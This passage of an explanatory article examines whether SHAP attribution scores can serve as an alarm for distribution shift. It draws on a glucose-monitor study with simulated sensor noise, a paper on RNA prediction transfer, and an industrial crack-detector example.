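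Without added noise, the model caught 89.6% of the coming lows (its sensitivity) and correctly gave no warning in 84.5% of the other cases (its specificity). Lows made up only 4.68% of the cases, so about 78% of these warnings were false. The current reading and its current rate of change had by far the highest SHAP scores.

The team then added independent bell-curve noise to the test readings, with a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 20% of each reading. They recomputed the features but left the model and the true outcomes unchanged. For each feature, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the training and test data, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time have a divergence of 0.15. The last column compares each feature's divergence with those of 1,000 random samples from the training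 data.

| Added noise | Mean divergence | Standard deviations from random samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00275 | −0.21 |
| 5% | 0.144 | 172 |
| 10% | 0.209 | 258 |
| 20% | 0.251 | 287 |

Even 5% noise produced a large shift, though the overall distribution of glucose readings hardly changed. This happened because differencing amplifies noise, while averaging reduces it. At a glucose level of 120 mg/dL, 5% noise has a standard deviation of 6 mg/dL. The average of an hour's 12 readings then has an error of 1.7 mg/dL, but the difference between two successive readings, taken five minutes apart, has an error of 8.5 mg/dL, or 1.7 mg/dL per minute. Elsewhere in the study, a standard deviation above 1.2 mg/dL per minute is one of the criteria for highly variable glucose, so noise alone could make a patient with steady glucose meet that criterion.

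The features that measure how much the rate of change varies gained SHAP importance as the noise increased. The model was fixed, so this is the same kind of increase as for accelerometer A, although a tree model's scores don't rise in proportion to the spread of its inputs. The model had learned that sharp drops often precede a low, and the noise created many false drops.

The model became worse overall at ranking cases by risk, and its specificity fell sharply. The article first lists sensitivity among the measures that fell, but then says it rose with the noise. A rise fits the team's explanation better, because a model that predicts too many lows will catch more of the real ones.

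Leung and colleagues also simulated a monitor that reads too high and patients who wear their monitor less often. These cases are useful for judging whether a change in SHAP scores is a reliable warning.

| Change | Mean divergence | SHAP scores | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% noise | 0.144 | variability of the rate of change rises | worse, with many more false warnings |
| Every reading 20 mg/dL too high | 0.020 | one weekly feature rises, no clear pattern otherwise | misses many more lows |
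| Monitor worn 10–20% of the past week | 0.053 | weekly features rise | little change |

Missing a low is probably the most dangerous of these errors, but it had the smallest divergence and no clear pattern in the attribution scores. A constant offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, so it does not change the rate-of-change features. When patients wore the monitor less, the scores changed clearly, but the predictions stayed about as good until use fell below 10%, when they became much worse.

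### Explanation shift

According to research on "explanation shift" described by Hemmat and Fatemi, tracking the distribution of attributions can reveal changes in a model's behaviour more sensitively than tracking its inputs or outputs alone. Two simple models show why this might work.

If a linear model gives the microphone a weight of zero, a louder factory changes the inputs but not the microphone's SHAP scores, so the engineer avoids a pointless alarm. Suppose instead that a model computes x₁·x₂ from two independent readings with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation later rises to 0.9. Checking each channel separately would not reveal the change, because each reading has the same distribution as before. But with the old recordings as reference data, each feature's SHAP score is x₁x₂/2, and its average rises from 0 to 0.45.

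In principle, though, attributions can't reveal a shift that the inputs don't contain. With a fixed model and fixed reference data, the scores are a function of the input, and applying the same function to two distributions can never increase the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. Attributions help in practice because a few hundred windows are too few for the engineer to compare the full joint distribution of 7,168 readings, but enough to compare seven channel scores, which reflect the parts of the input that the model responds to.

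Attributions therefore miss any change that affects only the target. If the plant adopts a stricter definition of a cracked ring, the same windows still produce the same scores, even though more of the detector's answers are now wrong. Only newly labelled windows would reveal these errors.

*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a case in which the relationship between features and target changes. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues proposed that stable feature importance can indicate whether a model will work in a new setting. Their models predicted how strongly RNA molecules in human cells responded to a gene-silencing tool, using a target estimated indirectly from the RNA levels themselves. A linear model explained 35.6% of the variance when tested on the cell line it was trained on and 33.1% when tested on a different one. When trained on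 measurements from day 2 and tested on day 7, it did worse than always predicting the average. They report that the SHAP ranking of features was stable between cell lines and less stable over time.

This is weak evidence for the proposal. The models had only two features, so the rank correlation between two SHAP rankings can only be 1 or −1, but the paper reports it as "High" and "Moderate" without numbers. To rule out leakage, the team also repeated the experiment with targets computed from a separate set of molecules. The linear model explained 5.1% of the variance in the original cells and 0.6% when transferred over time, and it did worse than predicting the average when transferred between cell lines. With these targets, transfer between cell lines failed more badly than transfer over time, though the paper says that the overall pattern stayed the same.

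### Changed scores as an alarm

The best argument for monitoring attributions is that it doesn't require the true targets. A plant's operators may not learn for months whether a bearing was cracked, but they can compute SHAP scores for every window. The scores may also suggest where to look for the problem. In the glucose study, the rise in the scores of the rate-of-change features pointed towards noise, whereas a count of warnings would not have distinguished noisy sensors from sicker patients.

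A sceptic can reply that attributions describe only how a model handles inputs it has already been given, so they can't show how it will behave on inputs far from those. On this view, attribution may not even be worth the effort, because looking for patterns in the model's outputs on the same test inputs could reveal just as much.

The glucose study supports the first part of this objection. On clean data, the most important features were the current reading and its rate of change. That ranking didn't show that 5% noise would do so much harm through features that measure variability. Similarly, the SHAP averages of 0.59 and 0.19 for the two accelerometers didn't show that the error could rise elevenfold. The engineer could calculate that rise from A's weight, because each unit of added noise variance raises the error by 0.667² = 0.44, but only because she knew that the model was linear.

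The objection is weaker when attributions serve as an alarm, which only has to detect a change in inputs that have already arrived. But such an alarm can be unreliable. In the glucose study, SHAP scores changed clearly in one case where the predictions hardly got worse, and showed no clear pattern in another where the model missed many lows. An engineer could reasonably inspect a sensor when a score changes, but an unchanged score doesn't prove that the detector still works.

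She could interpret an alarm better if she knew how each sensor's noise affects the scores, but the studies described here don't test this directly. Leung and colleagues had only one sensor. Hemmat and Fatemi tested score differences with equal noise on every standardised feature. Vedurmudi and colleagues added noise to the training data, which also changed the models.

The engineer can run the missing experiment on her own detector. She takes 1,000 recorded windows, adds realistic noise to one channel at three levels, and records how the detector's outputs and the channel scores change. Doing this for all seven channels takes 21,000 altered windows. Noise shared by two channels needs a separate test because it can change the results even when each channel's noise level stays the same. Testing all 21 pairs at the same three levels adds another 63,000 windows. If the thermocouple's score later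 doubles, she can check whether added noise had the same effect in her experiment and whether it also made the detector miss cracks.
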